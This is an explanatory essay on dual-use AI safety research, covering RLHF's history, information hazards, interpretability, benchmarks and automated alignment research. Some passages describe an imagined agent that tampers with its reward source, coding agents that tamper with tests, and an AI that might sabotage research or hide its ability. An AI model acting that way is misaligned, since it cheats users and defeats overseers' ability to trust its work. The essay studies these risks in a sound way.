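# Dual-use research in AI safety, and where to do work that may advance capabilities

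## What is dual-use research in AI safety?

Dual-use research in AI safety aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer but also makes it more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers worked on RLHF to get AI systems to do what people want. But people will pay for systems that do this, and those sales make it more worthwhile to build larger models. Researchers who share fears about AI disagree sharply over whether such work does more good than harm.

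Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and capabilities research aims to make systems able to do more. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) points out that a knowledgeable and quick-witted agent need not be honest or kind. Safety research is broader than alignment and includes any research meant to reduce harm from AI. The paper divides it into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting misuse and hidden behaviour), alignment, and systemic safety (reducing risks that arise in the society around the system). Safety research also includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output.

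Most of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and the superintelligent systems that might follow it. Some researchers think people could lose control of such systems, with permanent and possibly fatal results for humanity. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models and are the closest to building AGI. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI or something similarly powerful exists. If learning to control AGI takes years of work still to be done, anything that shortens timelines, whether a faster chip or a safety paper, leaves less time for that work.

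### Three meanings of "dual-use"

The term "dual-use" is older than AI safety, and people cause a good deal of confusion by using it to mean different things. Charlie Steiner (2023) distinguishes three meanings in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*.

Outside AI safety, a technology is dual-use if it can by itself serve good or harmful ends. Nuclear technology can produce electricity or bombs. Software that searches for new drugs can also search for poisons. Whether something is dual-use in this sense depends only on the technology.

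Within AI safety, "dual-use" more often refers to research that advances both alignment and capabilities, as RLHF clearly does. Dual use is a matter of degree. As the forum post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues, most practical alignment techniques shorten timelines somewhat and improve the odds of success somewhat, so what matters is how much a technique does each. Even a good estimate of that ratio is incomplete, because researchers usually measure "alignment" and "capabilities" on present-day models, and a gain on either measure may have little bearing on whether anyone manages to align a superintelligent system.

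Steiner's remaining sense is meant to capture that. In this sense, a dual-use technology is an important prerequisite of both good and bad later technologies. Steiner explains this with a game played on a diagram of technologies joined by lines, like the "tech tree" of a strategy game. Players start at the left and unlock technologies one after another, faster where they already hold strong prerequisites. Some nodes at the far end are superintelligent AI, with yellow marking versions that turn out well and red marking versions that do not. As soon as anyone unlocks a red or yellow node, the hastiest researchers start building it. The aim is for humanity to reach yellow before red.

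This would be easy with one player, but there are many, and they want different things. Some unlock whatever they can out of curiosity, some want profitable nodes along the way, and some rush for the nearest superintelligence of either colour. Others also want yellow but are hard to coordinate with. A strong player should take the shortest path to yellow that keeps clear of red. Because a weak player can't set the field's direction, it does better to guess where the field is heading and do research that would favour yellow when the field gets there.

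Steiner calls a technology good if unlocking it for free would raise the chance of winning, and bad if it would lower that chance. Which one it is depends on the state of the game and how the others play. For example, unlocking a node that is one step from red and two steps from yellow may be the right move when only careful players are nearby, but may lose the game when hasty players are crowding around it. Publication also matters, because it brings the publisher money and prestige for later work and lets everyone else build on the result.

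A weakness of the game, which a reader raised in the comments on Steiner's post, is that people disagree about the colours of the nodes. The reply was that a player can treat such disagreement as one more uncertainty, but that there is no "silver bullet". That seems right, and it limits what the game can do. Two researchers can use it to see what they would have to agree on before they could agree about a project, but often they don't agree on it. Steiner claims only that the idea should guide the imagination, but does reject both extremes: doing nothing for fear of side effects, and never letting side effects count against a project.

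### Order, side effects and dangerous knowledge

The idea that the order of inventions matters goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that a fully effective ban on a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons. A development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security.

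The same paper lists superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, even though the principle might seem to advise building safety first and capabilities later. Bostrom reasoned that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. People can therefore accept the principle fully and still disagree about whether it favors speeding up or slowing down AI progress. A more recent version of the dispute is about which capabilities to speed up. In the discussion of *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, one participant argues that current models are aligned enough for ordinary capabilities work to make them better alignment researchers, and offers as evidence that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is much more useful for experimental alignment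 work than the older Opus 4.1. The participant acknowledges that this argument depends on models staying about as aligned as they are now.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality. Suppose a researcher wants to improve model A's score on some measure of safety. The researcher might produce model B, which scores higher but is otherwise no more able than A, or model C, which scores higher and is also more able in general. C's extra general ability is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that greater ability can help or harm safety, so C's higher score leaves open whether it is safer overall, whereas B is a clearer gain. They do not say that the externality is bad in itself, but they want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and the more cautious ones to avoid the externality altogether.

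Knowledge can spread from a laboratory, just as a model can. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a prepared developer to act on without detailed instructions. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes imitation more likely. Attention hazards arise when someone points out the most potent item in a literature that is already public. A safety paper could create any of these hazards, for example by releasing code, showing that an approach works at all, or indicating which known method deserves readers' effort. Clumsy suppression is also risky, since an adversary may infer that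 hidden information is valuable.

Bostrom's example from military research closely resembles the problem frontier AI companies face. Suppose a country leads in weapons technology but can keep secrets for only about one generation of weapons. Inventing faster would then bring both sides to more advanced weapons sooner without widening the country's lead, perhaps reaching a level where wars are more destructive. The country may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an adequate lead.

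### Fission and pathogens

In 1939, physicists argued over whether to publish research that might help others build a bomb. Experiments had just shown that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if the split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", as Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris but got no reply, and in March Joliot's group published the finding that fission does release neutrons. Szilard's circle then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing while manuscripts went round laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed, and Fermi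 reluctantly went along. Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and funding. A mistaken press report had also suggested that Americans had already announced the discovery. In April his group published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

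Secrecy was more successful a year later. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University, eventually sided with Szilard. German scientists then mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them, with no government involvement. Both sides of the AI dispute can find support in this history, since one refusal ended the 1939 pact and withholding one measurement may have mattered enormously in 1940.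 By then, though, the war had changed many minds about secrecy.

Biology has gone from advice to formal rules. The United States Government's (2024) policy on "dual use research of concern", which succeeded rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017, starts from the observation that some research meant to produce beneficial knowledge could do serious harm with little or no modification. A stricter policy replaced it in July 2026, as the federal preparedness agency, ASPR, announced in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Under the new policy, the United States Government (2026) will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research meets this definition if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and is capable of serious harm to society. An independent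 body reviews borderline proposals before they receive any federal money. The policy is milder on publication and only suggests that journals consider extra scrutiny.

These rules mostly address misuse and accidents involving a particular organism, so a reviewer can check a proposed experiment against a list. No such list is possible for Steiner's game, because the harm depends on what other researchers later build.

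### Who sees a problem, and what they have to decide

In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes himself and Fermi as both cautious but disagreeing about what caution required. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. People arguing about AI disagree in a similar way.

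The case against dual-use safety research assumes that advanced AI poses a real danger of catastrophe, that its earlier arrival would make that danger worse, and that the research would bring it noticeably closer. To people who reject the first assumption, a capabilities externality is a benefit, because better AI arrives sooner. They also see little tension between safety and capabilities. Steiner, who does fear catastrophe, grants that alignment is "a type of capability", since a brilliant system that ignores its user's wishes is useless. According to the textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities*, more capable language models are also better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, though they may become better at deceiving people. Someone who expects no catastrophe can still worry about fraud or weapons, but those are reasons to guard against particular uses, not to regret general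 progress.

Some people who do expect danger are also relaxed about advancing capabilities. *Project Proposal*, an older forum post, reported something like a consensus that safety researchers need not worry much about this, chiefly because someone else would soon do the same work. Its author mostly agreed, but suspected that researchers might believe it because they wanted to continue their projects.

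Researchers who remain worried must decide what to do with their results and where to work. They can publish a result, share it with a few groups, keep it private, or abandon the line of work before it produces anything to share. Capabilities-adjacent work, which aims at safety, learning or influence but may also advance capabilities, is done at frontier companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities, and a researcher can also decline to do it anywhere. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that the effect of a technical idea depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A researcher's employer is usually the first to receive it, so the two decisions are hard to separate.

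## How can safety research make AI more capable?

Some safety research raises capabilities directly, because a model that does what people ask is more useful. Other work does so indirectly, by explaining why models succeed, creating tests that developers then train models to do well on, or showing that an approach works. The newest concern is the plan to have AI do alignment research, since an AI that can do that can probably do other AI research too. The commercial value of alignment is well documented, but the risk that interpretability will advance capabilities is still mostly a forecast.

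### Alignment makes models useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as an answer to a safety problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is hard to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensors, and a simple rule often produces behaviour that satisfies the rule but isn't what the designer wanted. The paper linked this difficulty to the wider fear that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from people's.

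The method replaces the written rule with a learned one. A system acts in a simulated world while a person watches pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward model learns to give each moment a score, so that the total for a clip predicts the person's choices. If the totals for two clips are R1 and R2, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

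exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

If two clips have equal total scores, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%. A clip that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 3 has about a 95% chance. Chess ratings use the same idea. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system to earn high scores from the reward model, and the system's new behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

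People needed only three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and they gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a good reward rule. This mattered because most researchers had assumed that training on human judgment would take too much of people's time.

OpenAI then applied the method to language. A model such as GPT-3 learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different skill from following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps that made GPT-3 much better at following instructions. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several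 of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where an answer should use only the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2%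 of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

The comparison measured which answers OpenAI's contractors preferred on requests from OpenAI's customers. The small model had not become more knowledgeable than the large one. RLHF at first made the model worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax", and Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it by mixing some of the original kind of training text back in. People can reasonably disagree about whether the result was a gain in capabilities, but some safety researchers count following clear instructions as a general capability, alongside reasoning and planning.

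It hardly matters to a company whether research is labelled safety or capabilities. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in aligning existing models was, at that point, more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. They also argued that alignment techniques should carry a low tax, because developers may not adopt those with a high one. That is a good argument, but it implies that developers will most readily adopt techniques that pay for themselves, and these also help fund the next, larger model.

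OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained in much the same way, in November 2022. UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and the bank's analysts could not recall a consumer application that had grown faster.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from the start and led OpenAI's team on it for a time, defended the research soon afterwards in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He starts from the view that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI, and to train on those judgments. He never expected the basic version to be enough, because people may be unable to judge the consequences of what a very capable system does, and a deceptive system could behave well until it was too late to correct. But it is hard to interest anyone in these problems before the simple method is running. More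 ambitious proposals also use the same parts as RLHF. In "debate", for example, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training again depends on expensive human judgments. Building RLHF therefore gave researchers a real system to study and experience in turning theory into working systems.

Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more later, but by then others would certainly have built it. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should also be small. Holding back useful methods might also make later progress more abrupt, because people underestimate clumsy models until someone makes them work well. Christiano also believes that most effective safety work will happen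 when researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind, so extra years at an early stage are less valuable than they seem.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it had removed a real obstacle to selling chatbots: companies could not stop them from saying embarrassing things. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a good deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and that the public had not noticed how far language models had come. He thought training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

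There is some evidence on how much RLHF improves models, but it is messy. OpenAI offered developers two related models, text-davinci-002, trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between them. Other participants pointed out that the two might also differ in their training data. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became hostile to some users. Habryka took Sydney as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

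Habryka was too quick to credit RLHF with nearly everything, but the evidence about average answer quality also supports Christiano's view less than it appears to. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst answers hostile users can get from it, and two models with similar average scores can differ greatly in how bad those answers are.

Another commenter argued that the safety researchers either achieved nothing, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. This answers the objection, but if starting early produced real safety benefits, it also really accelerated capabilities, and what matters is whether safety or capabilities gained more.

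Christiano concedes that methods such as debate, which RLHF was supposed to lead to, did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. Christiano had expected them to become interesting with much smaller models, and was wrong by about a factor of 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. Christiano still thinks the work was worthwhile, partly because it seems to have taken little time, but does not think that improving RLHF is automatically alignment research. Each project needs an argument that it addresses an important way AI could fail.

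Some researchers see the overlap as a benefit. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both aims, recommends alignment to capabilities researchers partly because it can help launch products. Its list of shared topics includes factual accuracy and interpretability. Work on accuracy can involve both kinds of research, since a truthful model needs correct beliefs, suitable confidence in them, and honest reports of them. Improving the model's beliefs is capabilities research, but making its reports honest doesn't necessarily make it more capable.

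### Understanding a model may suggest a better one

Much progress in AI has come from making networks larger and testing which design changes help. Interpretability could replace some of this trial and error. If researchers discover which internal mechanism lets a model perform a task, engineers can look for one that does the same thing but uses less compute, or notice that a competing design has no such mechanism. Such insights become more valuable as models grow, because testing each new design costs more.

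Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, raised this concern in 2023 while continuing to support interpretability. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and thought it important for the field to grow. But Soares worried that progress toward understanding AI well enough to make a real difference to safety would probably produce serious capabilities gains before that understanding was good enough to save anyone. Soares concluded that researchers would at some point need to keep part of the work private.

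The best-known example so far comes from work on alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which compares every word in a text with the others and so requires a lot of computation when texts are long. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic had found "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same thing will follow it again. In late 2022, a group at Stanford used this finding to work out why state space models, a family of designs that need less computation, were worse at language. The group tested them on two small artificial tasks, one requiring the induction pattern and the other requiring recall of which items were paired. The existing designs did badly, so the group built a new layer, H3, to handle both tasks. Models made with H3 nearly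 matched transformers at predicting ordinary text, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than a transformer of similar size. Researchers from the same laboratory soon used similar tasks to guide another design, Hyena.

This is limited evidence that interpretability advances capabilities. Recall tasks were a standard way of testing such networks years before anyone described induction heads, so the Stanford group might have found the weakness without interpretability. The models were also small. Around the same time, safety researchers who defend interpretability argued more broadly that they could not name a leading model whose accuracy gains came from it, and that people who build models did not seem to get ideas from it. They recommended judging a field by its measured results. For instance, work on making image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures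 tends to lower their accuracy on normal ones. If it became the best way to raise ordinary accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then move to other work.

That rule seems sensible, but it cannot settle the disagreement with Soares, who was talking about a more successful field than the one that existed. Frontier companies also publish little about how they improve their models, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that there are none.

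Companies have since begun to use interpretability in training. In 2025, Anthropic researchers identified patterns of activity inside language models that went with particular traits, such as flattering the user or making things up. Some training data strengthens these traits by accident. The researchers found that adding a trait's pattern during training and removing it afterwards left the finished model with less of the trait. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. By that measure, this was close to pure safety research, with little sign of the general improvement Soares had in mind. But customers will pay more for a chatbot that makes fewer things up, so such a technique can have the same commercial effect as RLHF.

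People may disagree partly because they have different ideas of what interpretability is for. Soares's warning fits a field that advances through a few large insights. Others expect most of the benefit to come from everyday software that lets any engineer look inside a model, and that improves because thousands of people use it. Such software would almost certainly help capabilities, since everyone who builds models can use a tool for finding faults in them. One defender of this view accepts this, and would rather have capabilities arrive six months earlier with engineers routinely inspecting their models than six months later without the tools.

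### Tests become targets

Safety researchers write evaluations to learn what models can do and how they misbehave. A good evaluation has clear tasks and reliable scoring, which a developer also needs to improve a model. The developer can use the scores to choose between versions, or write similar tasks and train on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI agents, describes capabilities research as a chain of steps that all have to go right. The steps include writing evaluations and catching unsafe or misaligned behaviour during training, so by OpenAI's account some safety work removes obstacles to capabilities.

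SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly a safety measure can become a target for AI developers. University researchers published the original SWE-bench in 2023 to test whether models could fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI used it in its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities, as one sign of whether a model could act autonomously. Some of the problems were unclear or unfairly scored, which made models look less able than they were, so OpenAI paid software developers to check them and released 500 that passed in August 2024. The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33% on the new one. This helped safety, because a risk assessment that underestimates a model is dangerous. It also gave the whole industry a better measure of coding skill, and companies soon put their scores on it near the top of their announcements of new models.

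The safety motive perhaps made little difference in this case. The benchmark started as a measure of capabilities, and companies selling coding tools had good reason to build a good test of their own. The concern about advancing capabilities is stronger for tests that nobody else would have made, though some of those measure behaviour that few customers would want to buy.

Training environments can have the same problem. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* illustrated this with an imaginary experiment. Alice trains an AI agent in a world that contains the source of its own reward, and the agent learns to tamper with the source. She adds a penalty for getting close to tampering, and the agent stops. Bob objects that a more advanced system would also explore its surroundings and gain abilities that it could later combine, so they add a reward for exploring.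 The agent now behaves well for a long time while becoming more skilled, then tampers with the reward source in a single episode. Alice and Bob have built a better model of how a dangerous system might behave, but they may also have shown that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable. The participant assumed that this lesson was already familiar, but worried that the more closely a test system resembles the dangerous one it represents, the more likely it is to work for the same reasons.

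Alice's agent is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Reward hacking was a practical problem even in early work on RLHF. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting human comparisons during training, because otherwise the system exploited errors in the reward model. When they stopped updating the reward model on the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

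For years, reward hacking interested mainly safety researchers, because a powerful system that games its instructions could do great harm. Coding agents have made it a commercial problem. Customers are cheated when an agent makes a program pass its tests by tampering with the tests, so every company that sells such agents wants to prevent this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this commercial incentive partly reassuring. Developers who cannot tell good work from work that only looks good will have trouble automating many valuable jobs, so he expects them to put a lot of effort into solving the problem. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who solves it removes an obstacle to much more capable agents.

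Whether a project on reward hacking helps safety depends on what kind of solution it finds. Companies have business reasons to watch for visible cheating and repair each faulty training task, even without help from safety researchers. But that may leave a model that cheats only where nobody checks. With "inoculation prompting", developers instead tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable, so that a model which learns to do so is less likely to pick up a broader habit of misbehaviour. Some safety researchers cite this as work that companies might not have done for commercial reasons alone, though others suspect companies would have done it anyway.

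### Success attracts imitators

Alice and Bob might speed up capabilities just by showing that a known method works better than people thought. A research programme takes money and years of work, so people are reluctant to start one that might fail. A convincing result removes much of that risk for everyone else, as Joliot's measurements did in 1939.

One of Christiano's aims for early RLHF research was to convince machine learning researchers that training on human judgments was practical, so that they would work on the harder problems. Most of them thought it was impractical. But any results that convinced them would also convince people who didn't care about those problems.

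Few companies were quick to copy RLHF. When Habryka and Christiano argued about it in early 2023, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory Habryka could name that had built its own RLHF system, and he did not count it as independent because former OpenAI staff had founded it. DeepMind had trained a research chatbot with RLHF in 2022, but a leading contributor had previously worked on the method at OpenAI. Most imitators came after ChatGPT. Five years of published research seem to have done less to attract them than two months of commercial success, which shifts some of the blame from the papers to the product.

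Habryka argued that ChatGPT owed its success to safety research, and that it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and drew about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Habryka was even more worried about the number of companies involved, because giant firms might be less careful than the small laboratories that had led the field. Habryka also thought governments would find it harder to regulate AI once Google and Microsoft were committed to it.

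Christiano agreed that releasing ChatGPT might have been a very destructive decision, but denied that it had created the interest from nothing. He argued that language models were already much better than most people realised, and that people would have found out anyway, probably by the time GPT-4 appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right, most of the money would still have come, a little later. That depends on whether GPT-4 would have caused a similar stir without ChatGPT, which nobody can check.

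Publicity can also help the people who want to slow AI down. Christiano thought it might even be good for the world to notice AI slightly earlier, and another participant expected a series of startling products to increase public support for regulation. Large companies might also welcome some rules if they could afford to comply and smaller rivals could not. Safety researchers count on publicity to build support for regulation when they publish demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, but a demonstration that frightens a government may also show competitors what is possible.

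### Automated alignment research needs an AI that can do research

Making superintelligent AI safe may take an enormous amount of hard work, and Carlsmith doubts that people can do it fast enough alone. He is most frightened by a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve other AI systems while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers. He therefore wants AI to do alignment research as well as the best human experts can. Building such a system should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. If people could eventually align a superintelligence by themselves, they could do it sooner with the system's help.

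An AI system that can do safety research could also work on capabilities, since both involve writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. In its September report, OpenAI says it aims to build an automated researcher that advances both deep learning and alignment, and that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". By then the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have the full researcher by March 2028.

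In November OpenAI published a follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that its agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may reflect better choices about what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the same months.

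The agents' skills are uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, they credited those ideas to people. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is direct evidence of AI research agents improving capabilities, though it comes from the people who built them.

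OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread this as more than three days of research output for each day of human work, but an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Outside evidence is scarcer, though The Rundown AI also describes an assessment by the nonprofit evaluator METR. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined benchmark tasks nearly twice as fast as before, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

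None of this shows that alignment researchers are causing the acceleration. Frontier companies want automated researchers to build better models, and would be developing them even if nobody had thought of using them for safety. This is the best reason to doubt that automated alignment research adds much to capabilities. The argument is less convincing for work that makes agents better at research in general, such as teaching them to plan experiments, if the people doing it would otherwise have worked on something else. The hope of automating alignment can also make a company's wider programme look safer than it is, and OpenAI gives that hope as one of its reasons for pursuing automated research.

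It also matters which kind of research AI learns to do first, and capabilities research has an advantage because its results are often easier to check. Carlsmith compares tasks by how easily people can check the results. The easiest are those that aim to make a number go up, as much capabilities work does. Much alignment research is like ordinary science, where experiments give useful feedback but take more effort to interpret. Conceptual work, such as deciding whether an argument about superintelligent systems is sound, is the hardest to check because people can do little except think about it, and experts already disagree. An AI that was secretly working against its developers would make all this research harder, since it might sabotage its work or hide how good it was.

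Carlsmith proposes starting with experimental alignment research and using it to develop better ways of checking the other kinds. Automating a job also takes a lot of tedious work specific to that job, such as collecting examples and building tools. Alignment is a young field with few examples and few experts, so companies that do not deliberately do this work for alignment may end up with agents that are much better at capabilities research than at alignment research. Safety researchers can favour alignment by working on alignment tasks in particular rather than on general research skill.

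They would still have to get companies to use the agents that way. Computing power moves easily from one purpose to another. In August 2026, new security restrictions at OpenAI cut the computing power assigned to training and experiments on its Astra models by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed, so the total hardly changed. A company that builds automated researchers for alignment could reassign them just as easily, and would have strong commercial reasons to do so.

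For this reason, Carlsmith does not think automation can replace restraint. Even excellent automated alignment researchers would need time and computing power, and they would fail if a company used its other agents to race ahead. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot assume progress on safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. On the weekend OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

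## How large is the effect, and can it be measured?

Nobody has measured how much safety research speeds up AI progress; there are only rough estimates. The most explicit one puts the harm from this speed-up at 1–10% of the benefit of safety research, but it rests on three guessed numbers. Critics who raise one of those numbers by a factor of ten or a hundred find that the harm is as large as the benefit. Researchers can measure a narrower effect, which is whether more capable models also score better on safety tests.

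### What safety tests measure

Developers cite scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, as evidence that a new model is safer. But a model may score higher just because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how far common safety benchmarks have this problem. The title refers to passing off gains in capabilities as gains in safety.

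They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes different benchmarks comparable. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighting of the columns that spreads the models out most. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total:

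score = w1 × z1 + w2 × z2 + … + w12 × z12.

Each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. Benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones get more weight. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, while a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

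Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, flipping a benchmark's scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They then calculated how well each safety ranking agreed with the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. They counted anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of about 0.82.

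These are some of their results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral judgments | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
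| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | It resists computer-generated "jailbreaks", prompts that get around its safeguards | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

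Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. A benchmark's subject did not reliably predict how strongly it correlated. For example, several benchmarks test whether a model withstands deliberate attack. ANLI, an older one built from questions that had fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 0.82, but all three jailbreak tests had negative correlations.

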